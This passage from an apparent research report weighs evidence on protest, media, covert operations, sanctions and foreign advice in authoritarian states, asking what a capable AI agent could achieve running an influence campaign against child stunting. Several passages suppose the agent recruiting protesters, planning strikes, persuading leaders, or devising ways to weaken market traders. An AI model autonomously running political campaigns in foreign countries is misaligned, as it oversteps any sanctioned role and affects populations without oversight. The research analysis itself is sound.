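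The effect was the opposite of what the threshold model predicts. Students who had guessed below 17% now expected a bigger turnout and were less likely to march than similar students who hadn't heard the figure. Students who had guessed too high now expected a smaller turnout and were more likely to march. About seven in ten had guessed too low, so the figure discouraged the larger group.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. A student who thinks the march will be big enough without him may leave it to others. Students also believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to bring a violent crackdown. Some may march to show their commitment, and joining a small protest shows that better than joining a huge one.

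Only about 3% of the sample, or some 37 people, went to the march, so the result depends on very few people's choices. It also relies on students' own reports, though a separate test suggested they were willing to admit to peaceful opposition. Most importantly, Hong Kong had annual marches and protected the right to hold them. Someone deciding whether to join the first protest in a police state has good reason to want others to join too. Cantoni and colleagues think the threshold pattern may still dominate in a single confrontation that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat.

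This result is consistent with earlier evidence from Russia, where the spread of the social network VK increased protest. People on VK could learn when and where to meet, what the government had done, and how many others were going, and the Russian study could not separate the effects of each. The Hong Kong experiment changed only what people were told about turnout. An agent that advertised large turnouts to everyone might therefore keep some of its best supporters at home. To avoid this, it would have to find out what turnout each person expected and how they would react to a larger one, which it could not do reliably without many private conversations.

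### Friends and the next march

Expectations about a crowd of strangers may matter less than which classmates are going. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with about 1,100 students that some of the same researchers ran at the same university a year later. They gave a random group of students an indirect financial incentive to attend the July 2017 march. They gave some of the others a similar incentive to travel into central Hong Kong on another day, to help separate the effect of marching from that of the money.

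The incentive raised attendance by 10 percentage points in 2017. The researchers offered no incentive in 2018, but students from the incentive group were still 5 points more likely to attend. About half the effect therefore lasted a year, which is high for a single intervention.

The researchers had also varied the share of students in each group who received the incentive, from zero to 75%. A group usually meant students in the same subject and year. The lasting effect appeared among students in groups where at least half had received the incentive. Those students also reported more new political friendships, but their political beliefs and preferences showed no statistically significant change after a year.

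People kept marching without measurably changing their minds, apparently because they now had friends who marched. Bursztyn and colleagues can't tell whether having friends there made marching more enjoyable or easier to arrange, or made staying at home embarrassing. They also point out that this need not conflict with the earlier experiment, because people may feel unneeded when many strangers turn out but still enjoy the day more with a friend.

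On this evidence, an organiser who can recruit sixty people would do better to take thirty from each of two classes of sixty than one from each of sixty classes. In a police state, concentrating recruits this way is dangerous because a single informer in a class could expose all thirty. Scattered recruits are harder to uncover, but the Hong Kong results suggest that they may stop taking part.

### Access without interest

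A campaign to influence the public can fail because people never look at its message. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for well over a year. Access alone had little effect, because few students used it to read foreign political news. Another group received the same access and temporary encouragement to read such news, including rewards for answering questions about it. These students began reading it, and many continued after the encouragement stopped. Their knowledge, trust in the government and view of the economy changed.

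The students seem to have underestimated how valuable the news would be to them until they tried it. This fits the East German case, in which viewers who could choose among Western programmes preferred entertainment. It also means a campaign could increase its effect by encouraging more people to read the news. Suppose, for illustration, that reading foreign news has the same effect on anyone who reads it, and that encouragement raises the share who do from 5% to 40%. The total effect would then grow eightfold, even if the articles were no better. But Beijing students are young, educated and used to the internet, and the researchers could reach them openly enough to run surveys and hand out rewards. A farmer whose neighbours might report him for owning a foreign radio would need a much stronger reason to try foreign news.

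A message can also change behaviour without changing private beliefs. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied a radio drama about reconciliation in Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. Over about a year, some randomly chosen communities listened to it in groups, while others listened to a drama about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' own beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed what they thought other people accepted, for example about marriage between groups. It also made them more willing to voice disagreement and to cooperate.

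Group listening may have been part of the reason, since listeners could see how their neighbours reacted. When a mother decides how to feed her baby, the apparent approval of other mothers in the village may influence her more than being convinced by a broadcast that a new practice is right. Changed norms could also matter politically where preference falsification hides how many people dislike the government. But the Rwandan drama had the advantage of government permission to broadcast, and Paluck did not measure whether it changed national policy.

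### Campaigns in democracies

Researchers have studied persuasion most thoroughly in American elections, where campaigns may contact almost anyone and can spend enormous sums. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of many field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, letters and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an immediate effect, but it had usually faded by then. One exception was campaigns that put unusual effort into finding the voters most open to persuasion.

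Advertising has a slightly larger effect when researchers measure it soon after people have watched. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 experiments they ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They showed randomly chosen people real political advertisements and then asked them about the candidates. The average effect was small, and it varied little with what the advertisement said, who had paid for it or who was watching.

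These results suggest that finding the right slogan is unlikely to swing an election. But competent professionals made all the advertisements, so the experiments can't show what a far better persuader would achieve. The advertisements also couldn't respond to people, as an AI system in conversation can. American voters in a general election are an unusually hard audience, since most already know which party they prefer and constantly hear from both sides. People who have heard only their government's account of the economy may have more to learn from an outside source, though they may also be more afraid to act on what they learn.

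### Where effort would pay

In these experiments, people's interest in the information, their friends and neighbours, and the routines of their organisations often mattered more than the quality of the message. The evidence for this is stronger from the American city trials and the advertising experiments, which covered many different measures and messages, so researchers could see how little the better ones gained. The Hong Kong and Beijing experiments varied the social setting or the encouragement but kept the message much the same, so a better message might also have helped.

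For the stunting campaign, the results favour modest designs. The agent could add feeding advice to existing vaccination visits instead of setting up a new service. It could teach all the mothers in a village together, so that each sees the others follow the advice. Above all, it would need the health minister to make the work a priority and keep asking about it after the trial ended. A good human adviser could propose the same plan, and the minister might still have many other priorities.

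## The statistical record of resistance movements and foreign pressure

Experiments with mayors and students test single steps of a campaign. The nearest existing comparison to a capable agent running a whole campaign is a state or a large movement, which can put many able people, a lot of money and years of work behind one aim. Political scientists have counted how often such efforts succeed. Some of the methods they counted, such as arming rebels or cutting off trade, work through force or economic pain, so their success rates are weaker evidence of what influence alone can do.

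### How often resistance movements win

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all sought to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or break away as a new state, which researchers call maximalist goals. Campaigns that relied mainly on nonviolent methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for armed campaigns.

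A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a "discernible effect" on the outcome. A campaign that won only significant concessions, such as limited autonomy, counted as a limited success. The effect can be hard to judge. When a ruler falls after a lost war and a year of strikes, for example, someone has to decide how much the strikes mattered.

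In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. Among those 565, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, 16% had limited success and 33% failed. For armed campaigns the figures were 26%, 12% and 61%. To count as a success, the government must fall or the territory become independent within a year of the campaign's peak, a shorter limit than in the earlier count.

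These rates cover all kinds of countries, and campaigns face worse odds in closed dictatorships than in most. Stephan and Chenoweth used a scale of democracy from −10 to 10 and estimated that each extra point raised a nonviolent campaign's chances of success, relative to failure, by 23%. A ten-point difference multiplies those chances by about eight ($1.23^{10} \approx 7.9$). The estimate comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the direction is what one would expect.

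### The failures nobody recorded

Movements that topple a government are better recorded than those the police break up in the first week, which may leave no trace, especially if nobody died. Stephan and Chenoweth called the resulting selection bias the major limitation of their study, and asked experts on nonviolent movements to look for failed movements they had missed.

The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq searched South America for campaigns that belonged on the list but were missing from it. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reports that he found thirteen, eleven of them nonviolent, and that only three of those eleven had succeeded, a rate of 27%, or about half the published rate. Adding all eleven to a list of 100 nonviolent campaigns with 53 successes would lower its success rate to about 50%, and his search covered only one continent. Chenoweth accepted that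 the first version of the data had missed some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for what to include.

Dworschak also reran the eight main statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book of the same title, which compare violent and nonviolent campaigns while allowing for other differences. In three of the eight, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, although the book's table marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote in the book, the marks referred to a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. The fullest model that showed an advantage used 134 campaigns, and its result barely met the loosest conventional threshold for significance. When Dworschak added a single failed nonviolent campaign, the result usually no longer met that threshold.

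That is a serious weakness, but one missing case would not erase the difference in success rates. The nonviolent rate would fall from 51% to the 26% of armed campaigns only if the list were missing nearly one failure for every nonviolent campaign it contains. The models also control for the number of participants, and attracting participants may be the main way nonviolence helps. Dworschak found that without that control, the advantage survived more missing failures, but some unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still explain it.

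Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that the book presented some results incorrectly and that modest changes to the models alter the findings. They see no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, but they add that this isn't evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists a working paper with Stephan, dated 26 August 2026, whose title calls the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mostly about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, but anyone planning a campaign also needs to know how often peaceful methods succeed. Missing failures distort that success rate more than they distort the comparison with violent methods, because armed movements can go unrecorded too. If three nonviolent movements died early and went unrecorded for each one on the list,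 the true success rate would be about 13%.

In a newer collection, *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, Chenoweth and Kang (2026) try to include every reported episode that lasted more than a week and drew at least a thousand people. This should help because it brings in many smaller failures. It still leaves out groups that the police stopped when they had only fifty members, and because it relies on English-language sources, it probably misses more episodes in countries that foreign reporters can't enter.

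### Why movements now win less often

Success rates for nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 they have been below 34%, according to Chenoweth, even though more nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s (96) than in any other decade since 1900. Armed campaigns did even worse, with a success rate of 8%.

Chenoweth mostly blames the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Recent movements have relied heavily on street demonstrations and neglected general strikes, which hurt a government more. Organising through social media draws a crowd quickly, but it builds few organisations that can plan or negotiate, and it makes surveillance easier. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns since 2010 have had a violent fringe, up from about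 a third, and this gives the police an excuse for a crackdown.

Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke their members into violence. Chenoweth accepts this but thinks the changes in the movements explain more. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that gets better at frightening people will face smaller crowds, and government agents may have created some of the violent fringes.

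If poor planning is the main cause, a capable agent could address it by working out a sequence of strikes, training organisers and helping them keep their members disciplined. If better policing is the main cause, that help would do less, and the agent's messages would give the police more to intercept.

### What outside support added

Foreign backing seems to help armed rebels more than peaceful protesters. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, open military or economic aid from a foreign state nearly tripled an armed campaign's chances of success but had no detectable effect on nonviolent ones. International sanctions against the government showed a similar pattern. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that activists may come to depend on foreign money and neglect local supporters, and that foreign backing may make a movement look illegitimate. Sanctions can also impoverish the people a peaceful movement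 needs.

The success of nonviolent campaigns seemed to depend on whether the security forces kept obeying orders. These campaigns were about 46 times more likely to succeed when there were large-scale defections. Much of that difference may reflect soldiers abandoning a government that was already falling, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data can't establish the order of events.

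Their measure of foreign support also leaves out most of what an influence campaign would do, including secret aid, diplomatic pressure and help from charities or exiles. In a later study, *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (2021), they looked at a wider range of assistance and were more hopeful about training. Movements whose activists were trained before the main protests tended to have more participants, fewer deaths and more defections. But trainers may have chosen the groups that were already best organised, so the training itself could account for much less of the difference than it appears to.

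### Secret operations and foreign elections

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 72 US attempts to change other countries' governments between 1947 and 1989, 66 of them covert and six open (*The U.S. tried to change other countries' governments 72 times during the Cold War*, 2016). A US-backed government came to power in 26 of the 66 covert attempts, or 39%. Her later book revises the totals slightly.

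The average combines methods with very different success rates. Support for armed groups overthrew the target in five of 36 attempts, while nine of 14 coups succeeded. The United States secretly funded and advised its preferred side in elections in 16 countries and spread propaganda for it, and that side won 75% of the time. Armed groups and coups work by force, so their results are weak evidence about persuasion, although coup plotters do have to persuade officers to join. The election campaigns are much closer to influence alone, but they require an election that the opposition can win, which a closed authoritarian state doesn't hold.

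A 75% success rate also doesn't mean that the operations had a large effect, because the United States may have backed parties that were likely to win anyway. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Dov Levin counted 117 US and Soviet or Russian interventions in elections between 1946 and 2000, and found that an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average. In a two-party race, three points would turn a 48–52 defeat into a 51–49 victory, but a party heading for 45% would still lose.

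Three points is a large effect for a political campaign, since ordinary canvassing and advertising seem to change few votes in American general elections. But some great powers used more than messages, promising the country aid if their candidate won or threatening to withdraw it. Levin also found that open interventions worked better than secret ones. Because great powers choose where to intervene, he had to compare elections that differed in many ways.

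In *A Vote for Freedom?*, Levin found that secret interventions in elections often made a later breakdown of democracy more likely. O'Rourke found that countries whose governments fell in US-backed operations became less democratic and more prone to civil war and mass killing.

### Governments imposed by force, and aid for democracy

An invading army can remove a ruler and appoint his successor, which is far more control than any adviser has. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten compared countries whose governments outsiders had overthrown with similar countries where nobody had intervened, and found no significant gain in democracy on average. People who think such interventions make countries more democratic usually point to West Germany and Japan after 1945.

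Some interveners went further and built new institutions, for example by organising elections. They did better, but mainly in countries that were already fairly rich, with few ethnic divisions and some experience of representative government. This is a bad sign for the last step of an influence campaign, when a policy has to work. Even an occupier that could give orders to every ministry usually couldn't make the new system last where local conditions were unfavourable. But a feeding programme is simpler than a democracy, and an invasion creates resentment that a quiet adviser might avoid.

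Democracy aid is much closer to the kind of campaign a capable agent might run. It pays for election monitors, courts, independent newspapers and training for civic groups, all without force. In *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (2007), Steven Finkel, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Mitchell Seligson found that American spending of this kind made countries more democratic, while other American aid had no detectable effect on democracy. They estimated that $10 million would produce about five times the democratic progress an average country makes in a year.

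The effect looks large partly because an average country makes very little progress in a year. Donors may also send money where reform has already begun. Finkel and his colleagues tried to correct for this with statistical methods, which are less convincing than random assignment. The study is good evidence that money and training can push a fairly open country in the direction it is already moving, but much weaker evidence about a closed one, where the ruler can expel the organisations that deliver the aid.

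### How often sanctions work

Sanctions are a form of coercion in which one state tries to change another's policy by making the present policy expensive. The standard count comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this standard, about a third of the cases between 1914 and 1990 succeeded (40 of 115).

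Robert Pape reexamined the same 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes. He argued that force rather than sanctions had settled 18 of the disputes, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six did not involve economic sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded about 4% of the time.

Most of the gap exists because Hufbauer's group asked whether sanctions had contributed to a good result, while Pape asked whether they had produced it without force. Elliott replied that governments rarely use sanctions alone, so a test that excludes every case involving force will find few successes. Elliott's point about how governments behave is fair, but Pape's question is closer to the right one for judging what pressure can do without force, even if he sometimes applied it too strictly.

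Selection bias also works in the opposite direction, making foreign pressure look less effective than it is. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a government willing to give in will often do so when sanctions are first threatened. Those sanctions are never imposed, so the record overrepresents governments that resist. Statistics similarly understate an adviser's influence, because they rarely include the ministers he persuades in private.

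Sanctions can seriously harm living conditions. In *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (2015), Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated that United Nations sanctions reduce annual growth in income per person by more than two percentage points, and that the total loss over ten years is about 25%. On Jones and Olken's estimate, a country would gain roughly as much in ten years from having a good autocrat instead of an average one. In *Sanctioned to Death?* (2021), Neuenkirch, Neumeier and Jerg Gutmann found that UN sanctions shorten life expectancy by a little over a year. Countries under sanctions are often already at war or badly governed, and no statistical method can completely separate the effects of those conditions from the effects of sanctions.

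The figures can also be false. A 1999 survey in Iraq, then under UN sanctions, appeared to show that the death rate of young children had doubled. Later surveys found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data. A government that wants credit for its nutrition programme has the opposite motive, to understate stunting.

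### The base rates together

| Method | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns | 1900–2019 | 325, including some still under way | Government falls or territory becomes independent within a year of the peak | 51% of those that had ended |
| Nonviolent campaigns, recent | 2010–2019 | 96 begun | Same | Under 34% |
| Armed campaigns | 1900–2019 | 303, including some still under way | Same | 26% of those that had ended |
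| Secret US support for armed groups | 1947–1989 | 36 | Target overthrown | 14% |
| Secret US support for coups | 1947–1989 | 14 | US-backed leader takes power | 64% |
| Secret US help in elections | 1947–1989 | 16 | Favoured side wins | 75% |
| US and Soviet or Russian interventions in elections | 1946–2000 | 117 | No success count; change in vote share | About 3 points on average |
| Governments imposed by outsiders | Twentieth century | Compared with similar countries | More democracy | No significant average gain |
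| US democracy aid | 1990–2003 | Countries compared year by year | Higher democracy score | Small average gain |
| Sanctions, Hufbauer's group | 1914–1990 | 115 | Combined score of 9 or more out of 16 | 35% |
| Sanctions, Pape | 1914–1990 | Same 115 | Target concedes, with no better explanation | 4% |

The last column doesn't give a fair ranking of the methods because some were used on harder problems. Helping a party that is slightly behind in the polls is easier than overthrowing a dictator, and governments often turned to rebels or sanctions because easier methods had already failed. The definitions matter just as much, as the last two rows show. Only the rows on vote share, imposed governments and democracy aid contain attempts to estimate how much the method changed the outcome. The other rows show how often the desired outcome occurred.

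The record also doesn't show how much greater ability would help. The United States lost most of its secret wars despite clever planners and large budgets, and a better planner might or might not have won them. An agent could do better without unusual skill by avoiding the method that worked least often, which 36 of the 66 secret operations used. An agent that declined hopeless projects would have a much better success rate than the CIA, but it would change fewer countries.

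### From a new government to better-fed children

None of these success rates measures living conditions, and a new government may feed children no better than the old one did. Chenoweth reports that measures of quality of life were higher after nonviolent campaigns than in countries that had civil wars. That is a reason to prefer nonviolent campaigns to armed ones, but a country with neither might do better still.

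When a movement does bring democracy, incomes seem to rise, but slowly. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. If a movement won in year five of a ten-year campaign, only part of that gain would arrive before the final survey of child height.

Resistance can end in catastrophe, whether a movement is defeated or partly succeeds. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad answered the mostly peaceful protests of 2011 with military force, and one of the bloodiest civil wars of the century followed. Bahrain's monarchy crushed its protest movement the same year. After Ukrainians drove out their president in 2014, Russia seized Crimea and backed a war in the east. Peace Science Digest, which summarises research for the public, reports that mass killings occurred in 23% of nonviolent campaigns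 and 68% of armed campaigns between 1955 and 2013.

Starting a resistance movement can make child stunting worse on average, even if the movement has a fair chance of winning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a movement has a 34% chance of winning, and that half of the new governments improve nutrition in time to cut stunting by three percentage points. The expected reduction is about half a point. If there is also a 15% chance of a civil war that raises stunting by five points, the expected increase from war is three-quarters of a point. Overall, stunting would rise by about a quarter of a point on average.

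A capable agent with this goal would have good reason to ask for less than a new government. In the 2007 edition of their book, Hufbauer's group found that sanctions succeeded in about half of the cases where the senders wanted a modest policy change, but in under a third where they wanted regime change. The data on resistance movements can't show whether modest demands also succeed more often for them, because they leave out thousands of campaigns for goals such as higher wages or women's rights.

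## Case histories of outside influence under authoritarian rule

Histories of single countries can sometimes explain why a government ignored outside advice for years and then took it, which statistics on hundreds of campaigns can't. But they can't show how often influence works. China, Chile and Myanmar are familiar cases because something dramatic happened there, and North Korea because its government has changed so little. Such histories are mainly useful for finding out what kept outsiders from improving living conditions, and whether better advice or persuasion could have removed that obstacle.

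### China: advice the leaders had asked for

When Mao Zedong died in 1976, China was poor and had a planned economy. His successors, above all Deng Xiaoping from 1978, wanted growth and were willing to learn from abroad. Their economists consulted Nobel laureates, World Bank officials and free-market fundamentalists, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2017). These foreigners were invited to advise, and they worked through China's leaders.

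China rejoined the World Bank in 1980. The World Bank's *China Economic Reform and the Role of Foreign Experts* describes Edwin Lim, a Bank official, as a central figure from the Bank's first mission and report, which it dates to 1983. By then Chinese villages had already made the change that probably did most to feed people, with little influence from foreign economists. Families had taken over land that communes used to farm collectively, and could keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. The Society of Professional Economists' *Unlikely Partners* explains that officials tried out rural reforms on a small scale and extended or curtailed them according to the results.

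They mattered more when the reforms extended to prices, most of which the government still set. Freeing prices could cause rapid inflation, and China's leaders had watched inflation lead to strikes and unrest in Poland. In 1985 the Bank helped bring Chinese officials and foreign economists together for a week on the Bashan, a cruise ship on the Yangtze. The guests included János Kornai, a Hungarian critic of central planning, and the American Nobel laureate James Tobin. The group discussed how a government that no longer sets every price can control inflation by limiting credit and total spending.

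The historian Julian Gewirtz, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Julian Gewirtz on Unlikely Partners*, thinks China would not have reformed as quickly, innovatively or successfully without the foreigners. The Chinese Communist Party officially maintains that the reforms were its achievement alone, according to ChinaFile's *Unlikely Partners*. The party has an obvious motive for saying so, but Gewirtz has spent years studying these exchanges and may overrate them. His claim is most plausible about speed, since Chinese economists could have learned much of the same material later from books or from Hungary.

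Foreign advice can matter a lot even if it only speeds up reform slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reform raised annual growth in income per person from 4% to 8%, and that foreign advice brought it forward by two years. Income in any later year would be about 8% higher than otherwise, because $(1.08/1.04)^2 \approx 1.08$. That is a small part of China's total rise, but in a country of a billion people it is a very large gain from a few reports and a boat trip.

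Advice taught officials who already wanted a market economy how to manage one, but it could not remove their opponents inside the party. In 1988 a plan to free prices set off panic buying, and the leadership dropped it. The Star Tribune's *Unlikely Partners* describes the support of Zhao Ziyang, the party chief, as critical to the reforms. Zhao lost power during the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. His advisers lost their patron, though Deng revived the reforms three years later.

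Part of the World Bank's success in China may also have come from choosing a promising client. *A Merger of Equals*, a study of their early contacts, finds that the Bank tailored its approach because it sincerely believed China could turn towards the capitalist world.

### Chile: a programme that waited for a coup

Between 1957 and 1970, about a hundred students from Chile's Catholic University trained in the free-market economics of the University of Chicago. They became known as the Chicago Boys. Chile was then a democracy, so they could campaign openly. Inkstick's *Chile's Chicago Boys* recounts that the newspaper owner Agustín Edwards financed a think tank for them in 1968, and that one of them, Emilio Sanfuentes, took over the economics page of Edwards's paper, El Mercurio. They also offered a programme to Jorge Alessandri, a conservative presidential candidate, but he rejected it.

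The armed forces overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, on 11 September 1973. By the next morning, the economists' 189-page plan, nicknamed "the brick", was on the desk of every major figure in the new government, according to *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship* on the history site Bunk. The plan called for lower tariffs, widespread privatisation and a value-added tax.

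The generals still hesitated. Bunk stresses a 1975 meeting at which Milton Friedman recommended "shock treatment" to the dictator, Augusto Pinochet. Soon afterwards the regime committed to the programme. But prices were still more than tripling every year, milder measures had failed, and Chicago graduates already worked inside the government. The meeting may have persuaded Pinochet or only confirmed a decision he was about to make.

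About 18 years passed between the first students' training and the adoption of their ideas, while the stunting campaign has about seven years to get its policy adopted. The chance to adopt the ideas also came through violence. The regime killed more than 3,000 people, tortured tens of thousands, banned parties, and crushed the unions that would have fought the programme. The case is therefore weak evidence of what influence can do without force.

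The economic results are disputed. The Archbridge Institute's *Chicago Boys Free Market Reforms in Chile* notes that people often credit the reforms, on anecdotal grounds, with turning a stagnant economy into the strongest in Latin America. Output fell by more than a tenth in 1975 and again in 1982, when many banks failed, and sustained rapid growth began only in the mid-1980s. Whether the reforms appear successful can therefore depend on the starting year. If output falls from 100 to 87 and climbs back to 100 over three years, growth during the recovery averages almost 5% a year, although output is no higher than before the fall. Infant mortality fell steeply through both slumps, probably in part because the regime continued milk and feeding programmes that earlier governments had begun.

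The coup would almost certainly have happened without the economists, and any government would have had to deal with the inflation. The economists made a difference to the policies that followed. Bunk quotes Arnold Harberger, who taught many of them at Chicago, as saying that their programme was too market-oriented even for Chile's traditional right, so other advisers would probably have proposed something milder. The generals had seized power without an economic plan, and the economists could persuade them by filling that gap in their knowledge. Under democracy, the economists had failed to win over the voters, manufacturers and unions who opposed the programme. More persuasive advisers might have failed too, because many of these opponents stood to lose from it.

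### Myanmar: an opening the generals had planned

Myanmar's army had dominated the country since 1962. In 2011 it handed power to a nominally civilian government under Thein Sein, a former general. The new government surprised many observers by releasing most political prisoners, legalising trade unions and lifting restrictions on the press and the internet. In 2012 Aung San Suu Kyi, the opposition leader whom the generals had kept under house arrest for years, entered parliament.

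Outsiders had tried to influence the generals for two decades. Western governments imposed sanctions, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) admitted Myanmar and relied on trade and quiet diplomacy. Both could claim credit for the country's opening. *Persuading Pariahs* compares rival explanations, including the generals' wish to avoid a sudden overthrow, their gradual acceptance of ASEAN's norms, and their desire for better relations with the West to balance China's growing influence. It warns that crediting every factor at once explains very little.

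The best evidence favours the generals' own plans as the explanation for Myanmar's political opening. USIP's *Myanmar* describes how the military spent twenty years planning in detail for a form of democracy that would preserve its position, helped at the end by a lucky combination of personalities. Sanctions had not cut off the generals' money, since Asian companies invested heavily in oil and gas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Myanmar Changed and What It Means* cites some $20 billion of approved foreign investment in 2010 and 2011.

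Brenner and Schulman (2019), in *Myanmar's Top-Down Transition*, conclude that the military partially liberalised the country to protect its power. In their reading of the research, neither protesters, rebels nor Western pressure forced it to do so, and the generals wanted to end their isolation and depend less on China. But Western sanctions had helped to create that dependence, so they may have contributed indirectly to the liberalisation.

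Once Myanmar's opening had begun, its government welcomed outside advice. *Burma's Turn*, a Project Syndicate commentary from March 2012, complains that Myanmar wanted guidance from international institutions while foreign governments still limited what those institutions could do there. Myanmar's ministers were already asking for help, so to remove this obstacle, a better adviser would have had to persuade people in Washington and Brussels.

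Brenner and Schulman think Western donors misunderstood Myanmar's opening from the start by treating it as a transition to democracy. The 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army and left it in control of its own affairs, so a careful reader could have seen that the generals had kept the means to take power back. They took it back in February 2021, after Suu Kyi's party won another election, and civil war followed. Recognizing the risk would have helped donors spend their money better, but it would not have given them a way to stop the army.

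Poverty was already falling before the opening and continued to fall during it, but the war has since undone much of the gain. Myanmar is now among the ten countries that contain two-thirds of the world's acutely hungry people, according to NE Herald's *Pakistan among world's top 10 hunger hotspots as acute food crisis deepens*. A UN-backed report covered in Arab News' *Pakistan among 10 countries home to two-thirds of world's most hungry* (2026) found that Myanmar's food crisis worsened notably in 2025. A temporary opening can still do children lasting good. Long before the coup, a child born in 2012 had passed the age when most stunting develops, and that child keeps any height gained from better food.

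### North Korea: the famine and the markets

North Korea is the real country most like the closed state in the test case. Its worst recent disaster, a famine, was partly avoidable. The famine began in the mid-1990s, after the country had lost Soviet support and the state's rationing system had broken down. The government blamed floods, but Noland and Haggard write in *Famine in North Korea* that food production was visibly declining years before the 1995 floods. They argue that the government could have kept importing food commercially or sought international aid much more actively, and was culpably slow to act.

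Nobody knows how many people died in the famine. Goodkind and West (2001) found conjectures ranging from about 200,000 to three million or more. Noland and Haggard put the toll at up to one million, or roughly 5% of the population. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) later reconstructed the population and estimated 240,000 to 420,000 famine deaths, and 600,000 to 850,000 excess deaths between 1993 and 2008 from the longer economic decline. Even the low figures describe a catastrophe, but if researchers can't estimate deaths to within a factor of two, they will struggle to measure the effects of a modest nutrition programme.

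An adviser whom the leader trusted might have saved a great many people by persuading him to ask for food a year or two earlier. The shortage was visible, so this would not have required superhuman foresight. The harder task would have been persuading a proud and secretive government to admit the shortage.

North Korean economic life then underwent its largest change for decades, which neither the government nor any outsider had planned. Households began to trade to eat. Local governments, party offices and military units also went into business (The Milken Institute Review, 2018). In a survey of refugees, Haggard and Noland (2009) found that markets had grown out of the state's failure, and that later reforms and crackdowns had made very little difference to many people. Refugees are likely to dislike the government more than those who stay, but dissatisfaction remained widespread when Haggard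 and Noland reweighted the sample to resemble the whole population.

For a time the government seemed ready to accept the change. In July 2002 it raised official prices and wages towards market levels and gave factory managers more freedom, and in 2003 it allowed formal markets. But in the autumn of 2005 it banned private trade in grain and tried to revive rationing. Noland (2006), in *Transition from the Bottom-Up*, suggested that the central authorities might be trying to reverse the whole transition.

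According to the Milken Institute Review, although reform promised growth, the leadership objected because it would also open routes to wealth, status and power outside the state's control. This is the political replacement effect that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. An economist could have explained the benefits of markets perfectly to the leaders and still changed nothing, because their objection was about power.

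### Confiscating the traders' money

On 30 November 2009 the North Korean government announced that new banknotes would replace all the old ones. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2010), a partisan outlet, one new won replaced 100 old won. Each household had a week to exchange up to 100,000 old won, and anything above that became worthless. Haggard and Noland (2010) report in *The Winter of Their Discontent* that a central bank official openly said the aim was to curb private trade.

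The new notes quickly lost most of their value as well. The black-market price of a dollar rose from 30 new won in early December to 530 by the end of January. A household that had exchanged the maximum held 1,000 new won, which fell in value from about $33 to less than $2. Food prices soared, and there were reports of protests. Noland described the government as retreating and letting the markets reopen. South Korean media later reported that the authorities had executed the official they blamed, although outsiders could not confirm it.

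Almost any competent economist could have predicted the panic. If the leaders didn't expect it, an adviser could have prevented a great deal of hardship by warning them, but finance department officials might not have dared to pass on the warning. An outside agent has less to fear from giving bad news, and in such a system this may matter more than knowing more economics. The agent could also have suggested a cleverer way to weaken the traders, and leaders who wanted to weaken them might well have preferred that advice.

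The retreat also shows that ordinary people could limit policy without an organised movement, because the government needed the markets to feed the country. The government later got round this limit by selling the grain itself.

### Aid, engagement and children's height

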